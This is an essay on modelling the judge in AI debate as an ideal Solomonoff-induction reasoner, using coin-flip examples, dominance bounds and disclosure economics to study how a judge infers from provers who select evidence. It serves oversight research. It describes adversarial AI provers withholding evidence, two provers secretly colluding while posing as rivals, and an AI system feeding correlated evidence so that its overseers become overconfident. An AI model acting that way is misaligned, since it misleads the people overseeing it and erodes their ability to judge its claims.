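# Solomonoff induction as a model of the judge in debate

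## Judging from evidence that others have chosen

A judge in a debate decides whether a claim is true from evidence and arguments that other parties have chosen. Courts do the same, as do safety regulators who read a manufacturer's own file. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a theory of how to predict from data. A reasoner that follows it starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. Using this reasoner as the judge gives an idealised model of judging, in which the judge has unlimited time and memory. The model can be used to study how much a judge could learn from interested parties if its own reasoning were not the obstacle.

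A prover, a term from the theory of computation, is a party that chooses what the judge sees. Provers are worth hearing because they know more than the judge. A cooperative prover wants the judge to reach the true verdict, while an adversarial prover wants a particular verdict whether or not it is true. The judge may not know which kind it is dealing with. The transcript is everything the judge has seen, in order.

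Much of the interest in such judges comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems when their answers are too hard for people to assess and reward directly. Two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which system said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving, Christiano and Amodei treat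 as something to test in each setting.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on a small image task. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels they revealed. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, so the pixels were verifiable evidence, meaning evidence that a prover can withhold but not forge. Irving and colleagues consider some evidence of this kind indispensable, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

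Researchers have since proposed several other forms of debate, including cross-examination and a version in which a prover faces an estimator that assigns probabilities to its claims. The British government's AI Security Institute considers all of them insufficient in some way. One open problem in its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether similar guarantees hold for methods that are Bayesian from the start.

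### Bayes' rule and the selection rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A judge who thinks a claim three times as probable as its negation holds odds of 3 to 1. When evidence arrives, the judge multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

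Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this form in a mathematical model of debate. A world in their model is a long list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals the value of one. They leave out lies, reasoning that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. Their judge ignores why the debaters chose those features and treats the arguments as if they had come up independently of anyone's purposes, which the two researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

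For a judge who wants the right answer, that simplification can be expensive. The evidence in a debate is never just the fact that a certain pixel is dark or that a certain trial succeeded. It is the event that a prover, knowing what it knew, put that fact forward. A selection rule is the policy by which a prover decides what to show, given what it knows. The probability of a transcript under a hypothesis then has two ingredients. For each body of data d that the prover might hold, the judge multiplies the chance of d under the hypothesis by the chance that a prover holding d would produce this transcript, and then adds up the results:

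P(transcript | hypothesis) = sum over d of P(d | hypothesis) × P(transcript | d, selection rule)

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same point in words. A listener who is told that the fourth flip landed heads should condition on the event that a speaker with a particular policy said so, which is different from the event that the flip landed heads.

### Ten flips of a coin

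Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and the judge begins with even odds. A prover has seen ten flips and wants the verdict "biased". Its selection rule is to show four heads if it saw at least four, without saying which flips they were, and otherwise to show nothing. The judge sees four heads.

A judge that ignores selection treats the four heads as the results of four flips that it watched itself. The 80% coin gives four heads with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 and the fair coin with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The ratio is 6.6 to 1 in favour of bias, which raises the judge's probability of bias from 50% to about 87%.

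To calculate correctly, the judge must work out how often this prover would have been able to present this evidence. That requires the probability of each possible number of heads in ten flips. The binomial formula gives the probability of k heads as the number of ways to place k heads among ten flips, times the probability of any one such arrangement.

| Heads in ten flips | Fair coin | 80% coin |
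|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.1719 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.2051 | 0.0055 |
| 5 | 0.2461 | 0.0264 |
| 6 | 0.2051 | 0.0881 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.1719 | 0.8791 |

Every row except the first allows a display of four heads. The judge therefore sees four heads with probability 0.9991 if the coin is biased and 0.8281 if it is fair, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Seeing them should raise the judge's probability that the coin is biased from 50% to about 55%.

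The judge would have learned far more if the prover had shown nothing. The prover shows nothing only when there are three heads or fewer, which happens with probability 0.1719 for a fair coin and less than 0.0009 for the biased one. An empty transcript therefore favors the fair coin by about 199 to 1.

The four heads give the first judge 2.7 bits of evidence and the second 0.27, where bits are base-2 logarithms of the likelihood ratio. The first judge treated the heads as four separate pieces of evidence and so overestimated their weight tenfold. UK AISI lists a similar mistake among the unsolved problems of AI oversight. An AI system may supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but are correlated, and so leave its overseers overconfident.

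Suppose a rival prover has seen the same ten flips, wants the verdict "fair", and shows four tails whenever it can. If both provers show four flips, there were at least four heads and at least four tails, so the number of heads was four, five or six. From the table, the fair coin gives this with probability 0.2051 + 0.2461 + 0.2051 = 0.6563, and the 80% coin with probability 0.0055 + 0.0264 + 0.0881 = 0.1200. The correct ratio is about 5.5 to 1 for fairness. The judge who ignores selection sees four heads and four tails and computes 0.5⁸ / (0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴), which is about 6 to 1 for fairness.

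So the careless judge, who was badly wrong with one prover, is nearly right with two, because each prover's slant offsets the other's. Economists have studied this pattern in the game theory of disclosure. How closely the slants offset each other depends on the numbers. If each side showed only three flips, the correct ratio would be 2.8 to 1 and the careless judge's ratio would be 3.8 to 1.

Two flips also remain hidden after both provers have spoken, and they greatly affect the odds. Suppose the judge sees the whole record, with four heads and six tails. Selection no longer matters, because nothing is left out. The ratio is 0.5¹⁰ / (0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶) = 0.000977 / 0.0000262, or about 37 to 1 in favor of a fair coin. If the two hidden flips had been one of each, it would have been 9.3 to 1, and if both had been heads, 2.3 to 1. The figure of 5.5 is the ratio for a judge who doesn't know which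 of these three cases it is in.

### When the rule matters, and when it is unknown

*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, gives the exact condition under which a judge can ignore the fact that someone chose the evidence, provided that messages are always true. The judge can rule out the worlds in which the message is false, and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged, if the message was equally probable in every world in which it is true. A prover who always reports the first four flips, whatever they are, meets this condition, but the prover in the coin example does not. Suppose that prover named its four flips, picking at random when it had more than four heads. If flips 2, 3, 5 and 9 were the only heads, it was certain to name those four. If all ten flips landed heads, the probability that it would name those four was only 1 in 210.

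The best-known case of this failure is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the host must always open a losing door that the contestant did not pick, and chooses at random when there are two, he opens door 3 every time the car is behind door 2 but only half the time it is behind door 1. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 for door 2, and the contestant should switch. A contestant who considers only that door 3 hides a goat will think the odds are even. If the host instead opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car, switching is a mistake, even though the contestant sees the same open door and the same goat. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition for ignoring how the evidence was chosen holds rather rarely, and in some settings cannot hold.

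The judge therefore needs to know the selection rule, but a real prover has no reason to announce it. Zack Davis's essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how badly a wrong guess can mislead the judge. In one example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and a truthful reporter says that the fourth, sixth and ninth of ten flips were heads. If the reporter would have mentioned those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Knowing the rule prevents the selection from misleading the judge. A judge who is sure of the wrong rule can become confident of the opposite of the truth even when every report is true.

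A Bayesian judge treats the prover's rule for choosing flips as one more unknown. In the earlier example of a single prover who shows four heads, suppose the judge gives equal weight to two rules: the selective one, and a blind one on which the prover shows four flips drawn at random. The probability of seeing four heads is then the average of the two cases. For the biased coin it is (0.9991 + 0.4096) / 2 = 0.7044, and for the fair coin (0.8281 + 0.0625) / 2 = 0.4453. The ratio is 1.6 to 1, which lies between the ratios for the two rules but much nearer to the ratio for the selective rule. Seeing four heads also raises the judge's probability for the selective rule from 50% to 79%, because a selective prover shows four heads much more often than a blind one.

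### A prior over every computable hypothesis

This judge still needed someone to give it two coins, two selection rules and a weight for each. It would have no such list for an unfamiliar prover, but Solomonoff's theory supplies both the list and the weights.

The first step is to treat the judge's task as prediction. Any transcript can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, just as a text file is on a computer. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that every problem of inference from data can be restated as predicting what comes next in a string. In the simplest arrangement for a debate, one more bit follows the transcript and records whether the claim is true, and the judge's verdict is its prediction of that bit.

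A hypothesis about a string is a program that prints it. To compare programs, the judge needs a computer to run them on. The theory uses a universal machine, which can run any program. Given a description of another machine and that machine's input, it prints whatever the other machine would have printed. The universal machine's programming language determines how long each description is, so the choice of machine has some influence on the results. The description length of a thing, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program on the chosen universal machine that specifies it.

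The weights come from imagining that somebody writes a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the first n flips spell out one particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and every extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior, written M, gives a string x the probability that a program written in this way prints something that begins with x. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, express it as a sum:

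M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that the machine has printed x by the time it finishes reading p, but not before. Without that restriction, the sum would count a program again for every string of bits that could follow it. The judge assigns probability M(x0) / M(x) to the next bit being 0, where x0 is x with a 0 added to the end.

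A toy machine can illustrate the sums. It is nowhere near universal, but the sums work in the same way. If the program begins with 0, the machine copies out every bit that follows. If it begins with 10, the machine reads the next two bits and repeats that pair for ever. If it begins with 11, the machine reads one more bit and repeats that for ever.

Suppose the judge has seen 0101. Two minimal programs fit. One is 00101, which means "copy 0101"; it has 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. The other is 1001, which means "repeat 01"; it has 4 bits and a weight of 1/16. So M(0101) = 1/32 + 1/16 = 3/32. For the string to continue with a 0, the copying program has to grow to 6 bits and its weight falls to 1/64, while the repeating program fits as it stands:

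- M(01010) = 1/64 + 1/16 = 5/64
- M(01011) = 1/64

The odds that the next bit is 0 are therefore 5 to 1. If the pattern holds for two more bits, the odds rise to 17 to 1, because the copying program needs an extra bit for each new bit in the sequence and the repeating program needs none. The copying program is never ruled out, however long the pattern continues.

Rathmanner and Hutter trace the two halves of this behaviour to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation consistent with the observations, and the advice to prefer the simplest comes from William of Ockham. The universal prior includes them all and gives shorter ones more weight. Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, the same as any other string of that length. Yet no one who saw it would believe a fair coin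 had produced it, since a very short program prints the same string. On the toy machine, the program 111 prints it and has weight 1/8.

The hypotheses also include random processes. On the toy machine, the opening bit 0 followed by coin flips yields a random string, so that single bit amounts to the hypothesis "these are fair coin flips", with a prior weight of 1/2. This hypothesis gives 0101 a probability of 1/16, and 1/2 × 1/16 is the 1/32 already counted. A universal machine does this for every random process that a program can simulate, including an 80% coin. That is why Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, can describe the method as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the mixture has to include processes that may stop producing output, because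 some programs print part of a string and then run forever without printing more. M(x0) and M(x1) can therefore add up to slightly less than M(x). No general method can tell which programs will stop printing, so nobody can compute M exactly.

A universal judge starts from M and updates on the transcript by Bayes' rule. In the coin debate, its hypotheses include programs that pick one of the two coins, simulate ten flips, apply a selection rule, and print what the prover shows, followed by which coin it was. The selection rule is part of the program, so a more elaborate rule takes more bits. If "show four heads whenever possible" takes three bits more than the blind rule, "show four flips at random", the judge starts with odds of 2³ = 8 to 1 on the blind rule. Considering only these two rules, it treats the first four heads as evidence of 3.2 to 1 for bias, which is too strong if the prover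 is in fact selective. But seeing four heads also lowers the odds on the blind rule to about 2 to 1. If the prover returns with new coins, half of them biased, and shows four heads every time, the odds after the third debate are 7 to 1 that it is choosing what to show. By then, the weight the judge gives to four heads has fallen most of the way to 1.2 to 1, the correct value for a selective prover.

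## The case for Solomonoff induction as the ideal judge

In the coin debates, the universal judge inferred from a prover's behaviour that the prover was being selective, without being told. It can be treated as the ideal judge because it could do the same with any prover, in any world, that a computer program can simulate, and because theorems limit the loss from its mistakes. It has unlimited time and memory, so its remaining errors come from its starting weights or from what the transcript does not settle.

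Debate designers can change what provers must show, so it helps them to know how much of a judge's error comes from the evidence. In the ten-flip coin example, suppose an ideal judge knows the selection rules and starts with even odds between the fair coin and the 80% coin. If only the prover who wants the verdict "biased" takes part, the judge's best strategy is to answer "biased" when it sees four heads and "fair" when it sees nothing, and it is wrong 41% of the time. If the rival prover also takes part and shows four tails whenever it can, the judge's error rate drops to 15%.

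Showing the judge all ten flips would not make it more accurate. The full record favours the fair coin if there are six heads or fewer, and the biased one if there are seven or more. The two provers already reveal which coin the full record favours, because the rival can show four tails only if there were at most six heads. The hidden flips can change the judge's confidence but not its verdict. If real jurors heard both provers and were wrong 25% of the time, the evidence would account for 15 percentage points of that error and the jurors' reasoning for the other 10.

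An ideal judge also gives a standard for arguments that people find hard to weigh. In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, it is enough to find a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. They admit that this becomes delicate when an argument combines several weak sources of evidence, and that people often have trouble judging such arguments. An ideal judge can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a refutation weakens the argument. Five independent facts that each favour a claim by 3 to 1 together favour it by 243 to 1, and if the opponent shows that one of them is worthless, the other four still favour it by 81 to 1. A judge that keeps track of selection rules would also think it more likely that the prover picks misleading facts, and would trust the other four less.

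### Why model a judge without limits

Yudkowsky uses the history of computer chess to defend unlimited reasoners. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could really play the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could do it, given enough computing power. Yudkowsky argues that someone who can write a program for an unlimited computer at least understands what work must be done and can then look for an efficient way to do it. The sceptical character in his dialogue replies that finding the efficient way may require new insights into the problem, or even a conceptual revolution.

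The comparison is too generous to Solomonoff's method, because a search through every possible game of chess would end after an absurdly long time, whereas no finite amount of computing gives M exactly. Some defenders of unlimited models therefore require the unlimited method to be the limit of methods that real computers can run. M meets this condition in one sense, since a computer that runs more and more programs for longer and longer gets totals that rise towards M(x), though nothing indicates how far below it they still are. If that is good enough, a researcher can ask what a judge should infer from a prover's behaviour without first working out how a machine would find the right model of the prover.

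Cole Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) defends this approach. AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Wyeth points out that nearly all theory idealises something, so an idealisation should be judged by whether it helps. One reason to think this one does is that a neural network trained to predict text is itself close to a black-box predictor.

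Wyeth discusses debate separately, as a problem of designing incentives so that a weaker agent can find the truth by listening to stronger ones. A universal judge is instead the stronger agent, since it can out-compute any prover that runs on a computer. Its only disadvantage is that it sees nothing except the transcript. The model is therefore suited to studying what provers can hide, but it leaves out the difficulty of following an argument that is too long or too clever for the judge.

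### Where the idea comes from

Nobody seems to have set out the whole proposal in one place, and it has no recognised author. Its mathematics comes from work on prediction in general. Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered several models of prediction, one of which, Sterkenburg recounts, was a weighted mixture of all computable probability distributions. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the exact framework in 1970 and 1971. In 2007 Hutter argued that the method essentially solves the philosophical problem of induction (what justifies conclusions from experience). Rathmanner and Hutter later expanded that argument, and they regard the method as a gold standard that practical methods can approximate.

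The nearest precedent in work on debate is Kovařík and Carey's model. Its judge knows the correct prior over worlds and updates on it without error, but hears only 2N facts, N from each debater. Each debater answers with a number and scores better the closer that number is to the judge's final estimate, compared with the opponent's number. Kovařík and Carey ask how far the most persuasive answer can be from the truth. If the true answer depends on at most N features of the world, the most persuasive answer must be correct, because either debater could reveal every relevant feature alone. Since the judge makes no reasoning errors, a result like this concerns only the rules of the debate. Unlike this judge, a universal judge would not need anyone to supply its prior, and it would take into account why the debaters chose the features they revealed.

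Bayesian methods also interest researchers in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. UK AISI expects that any Bayesian counterparts to the theorems in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) must be weaker, because even basic Bayesian inference over a network of manageable size takes exponential time in general. A theorem might guarantee only that no one could ever use outcomes to tell the system's probabilities from the true posterior, the probabilities a perfect Bayesian would reach from the same evidence.

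That target is well defined only once someone fixes a prior. UK AISI's example of a Bayesian method is the "scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. It would assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, so people could ask what it believes and not just what a human would say. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists the prior for such a system, including the language for expressing it, among the open problems. Solomonoff's theory offers one answer, a prior that covers every computable hypothesis and is expressed in the language of the universal machine.

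Interest in idealised theorems about oversight has grown in 2026. In June, staff from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution, a research organisation. It wants to prove that a training method such as debate approaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as training time and data increase. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks themselves, and accepts that its proofs will rest on assumptions about training. Its co-founder Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal, gave the reason in an August interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments on them cannot show how systems much stronger than these would argue, but a mathematical model can describe such systems directly. A universal judge would be an extreme example of such a model.

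### The world and the provers as one program

The programs that the universal judge weighed in the coin debates are examples of a general form. Each describes the world and the provers together, and does the following:

1. It picks a world w at random from some distribution. The world determines whether the claim is true.
2. It works out what each prover knows in that world. Call this d, as before.
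3. It lets the provers take turns. On each turn, one prover's selection rule receives that prover's knowledge and the transcript so far, and returns the next message.
4. It prints the messages in order, followed by one more bit, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The probability that such a program gives a transcript, written μ, extends the earlier formula for selected evidence to many worlds and many turns:

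μ(transcript) = sum over w and d of P(w) × P(d | w) × product over turns of P(message | d, transcript so far, selection rule)

The judge's verdict is still its prediction of the last bit. It doesn't need to be told to distrust interested parties, because μ already includes the discount for selection and whatever a prover's silence reveals.

The scheme also covers many other kinds of conduct. A selection rule may output false statements. If it produces the same speech whether or not the claim is true, the speech doesn't change the judge's odds on the claim. The judge can also consider the hypothesis that two provers are pretending to be rivals but have agreed on the outcome. Describing their agreement takes extra bits, so this hypothesis starts with a lower prior, but the judge will come to favour it if the provers keep missing obvious replies to each other.

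The description length of the whole program, K(μ), is at most the length of a program for the world plus the length of one for the selection rules, plus a few bits to join them. A short rule can replace a long table. For example, "show heads and hide tails" determines what to show for each of the 1,024 possible records of ten flips. A stated goal can also serve as a rule if a program can work out how to pursue it. This bound does not cover a prover who calculates exactly what would sway the universal judge, because no program can compute that judge's opinions.

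### Dominance

The guarantees for the universal judge all follow from one inequality, which mathematicians call dominance:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), up to a constant factor

The inequality holds for every string x and every computable distribution μ. The proof imagines that coin flips write the machine's program. The shortest program that specifies μ, written so that the machine can tell where it ends, is K(μ) bits long, so the first K(μ) flips spell it out with probability 2^(−K(μ)). If they do, the machine can use the later flips to draw a string from μ, and its output then begins with x with probability μ(x). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the right-hand side. M(x) cannot be smaller, because this is only one of the ways the machine could print x. The constant factor accounts for the instructions that turn coin flips into draws from μ. It depends on the machine but not on μ or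 x, and the calculations below leave it out.

On the toy machine, the fair-coin hypothesis contributed 1/32 to M(0101). Dominance requires M(0101) to be at least 1/32, and it came to 3/32.

In a debate, dominance means that the judge gives the truth some weight from the start, as long as a program can describe the world and the provers. After the transcript x, the hypothesis μ holds a share of the total weight equal to 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) / M(x). If μ is true, the ratio M(x) / μ(x) averages at most 1, and the chance that it ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%, however long the debate goes on. The true hypothesis therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting share. The selection rules are part of μ, so this bound holds even when the provers are adversarial. They cannot reliably keep reducing the true hypothesis's share, but they can still win debates by withholding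 evidence, as the lone coin prover does.

### A guarantee for every transcript

A predictor that gives probabilities needs a penalty that reflects how confident it was. Log-loss charges it minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that it gave to what happened. That is 1 bit for an event it thought had a probability of 1/2, and about 3.3 bits for one it thought had a probability of 1/10. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their log-losses add up, and the judge's total over a transcript x is −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives

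−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The judge's total log-loss exceeds that of μ by no more than the description length of μ. For the string 01010101 on the toy machine, the copying program is 9 bits long and "repeat 01" is 4 bits long, so M is 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻⁴, or about 0.0645, and the judge's total log-loss is 3.96 bits. A predictor that was certain of the pattern from the start would have zero log-loss. The difference between the two never exceeds 4 bits, however long the pattern continues.

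The coin debates show how such a loss is spread over time. Suppose again that half the coins are biased and that the judge starts with odds of 8 to 1 on the blind rule, which gives the selective rule a weight of 1/9. The prover is selective and shows four heads in every debate. Someone who knew the rule would give this a probability of 0.914 each time. The table compares the judge's predictions with that person's, counting only what the prover shows, not the verdicts.

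| Debate | Judge's probability of four heads | Difference from 0.914 | Extra log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.602 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.236 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.04 |

The extra losses from not knowing the rule total 3.16 bits after five debates, and almost all of that comes from the first three. The total can never exceed log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, because the selective rule began with a ninth of the weight.

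The bound on log-loss holds for every string, even one an adversary composed, whether or not μ is true. Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a prediction method might be universal. It might succeed in every computable world, which helps only if the actual world is computable, an assumption he finds hard to evaluate. Or it might do nearly as well as any method a computer could run. He compares this second sense with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds wherever success is possible.

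In the second sense, μ is a rival judge, such as a set of court rules, a trained neural network, or a sceptic's habit of halving every advocate's estimate. If a 500-bit program can carry out the rival's method, the universal judge's total log-loss on any series of debates is at most 500 bits greater. Over 10,000 debates, that is at most 0.05 bits per debate on average, about the same as giving the truth a probability of 0.87 where the rival gave it 0.90. However, the bound compares the two judges on the same transcripts. Provers facing the rival might have argued differently, and the bound does not cover the transcripts they would have produced.

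No judge that a computer can run has a guarantee of this strength. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, another program can run it and print whichever next bit it gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit on every bit of the sequence, although the sequence is computable and a predictor that used the program would lose nothing. Any real judge is vulnerable to some prover of this kind. The universal judge's total loss against the same program would be limited, which is one reason to take an uncomputable judge as the ideal.

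### The bound on expected error, and its price

If μ is the true description of the world and the provers, dominance also limits how far the judge's probabilities stray from the right ones. Here the right probability of the next bit is the one that somebody who knew μ would give. Averaged over the transcripts that μ produces, the judge's extra log-loss is still at most K(μ). That total is a sum of separate amounts for each bit. If the right probability of a 1 is p and the judge says q, the amount for that bit is the average extra log-loss from saying q, which information theorists call the relative entropy of p and q. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, relates it to the size of the error:

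(p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × relative entropy

Adding this up over all bits gives Solomonoff's bound:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.347 × K(μ)

The total error stays finite even if the debates never end. With probability 1, errors above any fixed size therefore eventually stop, and the judge's predictions converge on the right ones. Sterkenburg derives the same convergence from a general theorem about Bayesian mixtures.

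Suppose the shortest program for the world and the selection rules is 500 bits long. The total squared error is then at most about 173. Each round is the prediction of one bit, and a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total. The bound therefore allows up to about 17,300 rounds with an error of 0.1, or about 690 with an error of 0.5.

How much these errors matter depends on where they fall. At 8 bits per character, 17,300 bits make up about a page of text, and the judge could use up its entire error allowance while learning how the provers write. But the bound also allows the judge to be off by 0.1 on the verdict in each of 17,300 debates. It doesn't guarantee an accurate verdict in any single debate, since a completely wrong verdict adds only 1 to a total squared error that may reach 173. Over a long series of debates, the verdict bits can correct the judge only if the truth is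 revealed after each debate, which leaves open whether a judge that predicts transcripts well can also identify what is true.

A length of 500 bits is also modest, at only about 60 characters of text. A neural network with a billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 billion bits, and a program that contained all the weights would raise the bound to about 2.8 billion. A program that trained the network from scratch could be shorter, but it would have to contain or generate the training data.

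The judge can make many of these errors before the debate begins. The total includes errors in all its predictions, starting with the first bit it sees, and Rathmanner and Hutter also give bounds on the errors that remain after it has seen some data. A judge that had first read a library and the records of thousands of earlier debates would already have made most of its mistakes about language, physics and the usual tricks of advocates. Its remaining errors in a new debate would mainly concern things it could not have read about, such as the facts of the case and any habits peculiar to these provers.

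## The case that rivalry between provers matters more than the judge's prior

A universal judge has to consider every selection rule that a program can express to avoid being misled by its provers. Arguments mainly from economics suggest that a debate can make most of this work unnecessary. If the provers want opposite verdicts and can prove what they say, any mistake by the judge gives one of them a reason to correct it. The truth may then come out even if the judge knows little and doesn't suspect the provers of misleading it. On this view, a designer should worry about the provers' incentives and the quality of the evidence before the judge's prior.

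Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Their answer depends on the judge, because one who understands the parties' motives and knows which facts matter may not need competition at all.

### A seller whose quality runs from 1 to 5

A seller has a product whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and a buyer will pay whatever quality he expects. The seller is the prover and the buyer is the judge. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. It may also stay silent, but it cannot lie. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, which is 3. That situation cannot last:

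1. When silence earns 3, sellers of quality 4 and 5 do better by proving their quality.
2. The buyer realises that silent sellers now have quality 1, 2 or 3, and pays them 2. Sellers of quality 3 then gain by proving it.
3. Only qualities 1 and 2 are left, so the buyer pays 1.5 for silence, and sellers of quality 2 prove theirs.
4. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has quality 1, and pays 1.

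Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A buyer who hears that a box holds at least six apples should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this extreme scepticism, meaning that the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with what the seller has shown.

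Milgrom's proof needs no sequence of steps. Any seller can prove its product's quality and get the matching price, so no seller accepts less. A buyer who interprets sellers correctly pays the right price on average, so no seller can get more than its product is worth unless another gets less. Each seller therefore gets exactly what its product is worth.

The buyer's prior affects the order in which sellers prove their quality, but not the final price. Suppose 96% of products have quality 5 and 1% have each quality from 1 to 4. The buyer will at first pay 4.9 for a product whose seller stays silent. Sellers with quality 5 still gain by proving it, and once they do, the average quality among silent sellers falls to 2.5. Sellers with quality 3 and 4 then prove theirs, followed by those with quality 2, and the buyer ends up paying a silent seller 1, as before.

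The argument does need several other assumptions. Evidence must be free to check, and the buyer must know that the seller knows the quality. Milgrom concedes that in his model the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". The buyer must also act on the proof he receives. If he ignored all reports, the seller would have no reason to make informative ones, and Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to respond to each report in his own interest. Above all, the buyer must be suspicious. If he keeps paying 3 when the seller says nothing, he will overpay for every product of quality 1 or 2.

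### Two parties before a trusting judge

Suppose there is also a rival who knows the quality, can prove it, and wants the buyer to pay as little as possible. The trusting buyer still takes silence to mean 3. The seller proves the quality if it is 4 or 5, the rival proves it if it is 1 or 2, and the buyer is already right if it is 3. He doesn't need to consider why anyone spoke, and his prior doesn't affect what he ends up believing, because the rival gains by correcting an estimate that is too high and the seller gains by correcting one that is too low.

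According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this result generally requires that, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants the judge to know them. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. But they also find that if the parties are rivals in only some respects, an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge may still go wrong, and competition is enough only together with scepticism.

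Both parties in this example could prove the exact quality. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study parties who speak in turn and can prove much less. Even a limited ability to prove things may be enough. Suppose the seller may name any quality, and the rival can prove a false number false but cannot prove the right one. The buyer believes the seller's number unless the rival refutes it. If the rival does, the buyer pays 1. A seller who overstates the quality ends up with 1, and one who understates it gets less than it could have had. The seller therefore names the true quality, even though neither party can prove it.

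This buyer knows which way each party leans, but Lipman and Seppi look for rules that lead to full and correct conclusions even when the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that if the judge knows only that the preferences conflict, the speakers need surprisingly little ability to prove things. Their theory resembles the hope behind AI debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it assumes that refutations exist and that a judge can recognise one.

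### A jury that takes evidence at face value

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, consider a jury that starts with a bias and treats selected evidence as a random sample. Their litigants also have to pay for evidence. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes the model in terms of coin flips. The question is how often a coin lands heads, and the litigants already know the answer, p. The plaintiff wants a high estimate, pays a fixed cost for each flip, and reports only heads. The defendant wants a low estimate and reports only tails. The jury's prior works like a number of imaginary flips, a heads and b tails, which it adds to the real ones:

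estimate = (a + heads) / (a + heads + b + tails)

The reason this jury gets the answer right is that each litigant keeps flipping until another item of evidence would cost more than it gains. Write H for a + heads, T for b + tails, and c for the cost of a flip as a share of the amount at stake. One more head raises the estimate by about T/(H + T)². It costs c/p on average, because the plaintiff needs 1/p flips to get one. One more tail lowers the estimate by about H/(H + T)² and costs c/(1 − p). When both litigants stop, gain equals cost for each of them, and dividing one equation by the other gives

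H / T = p / (1 − p)

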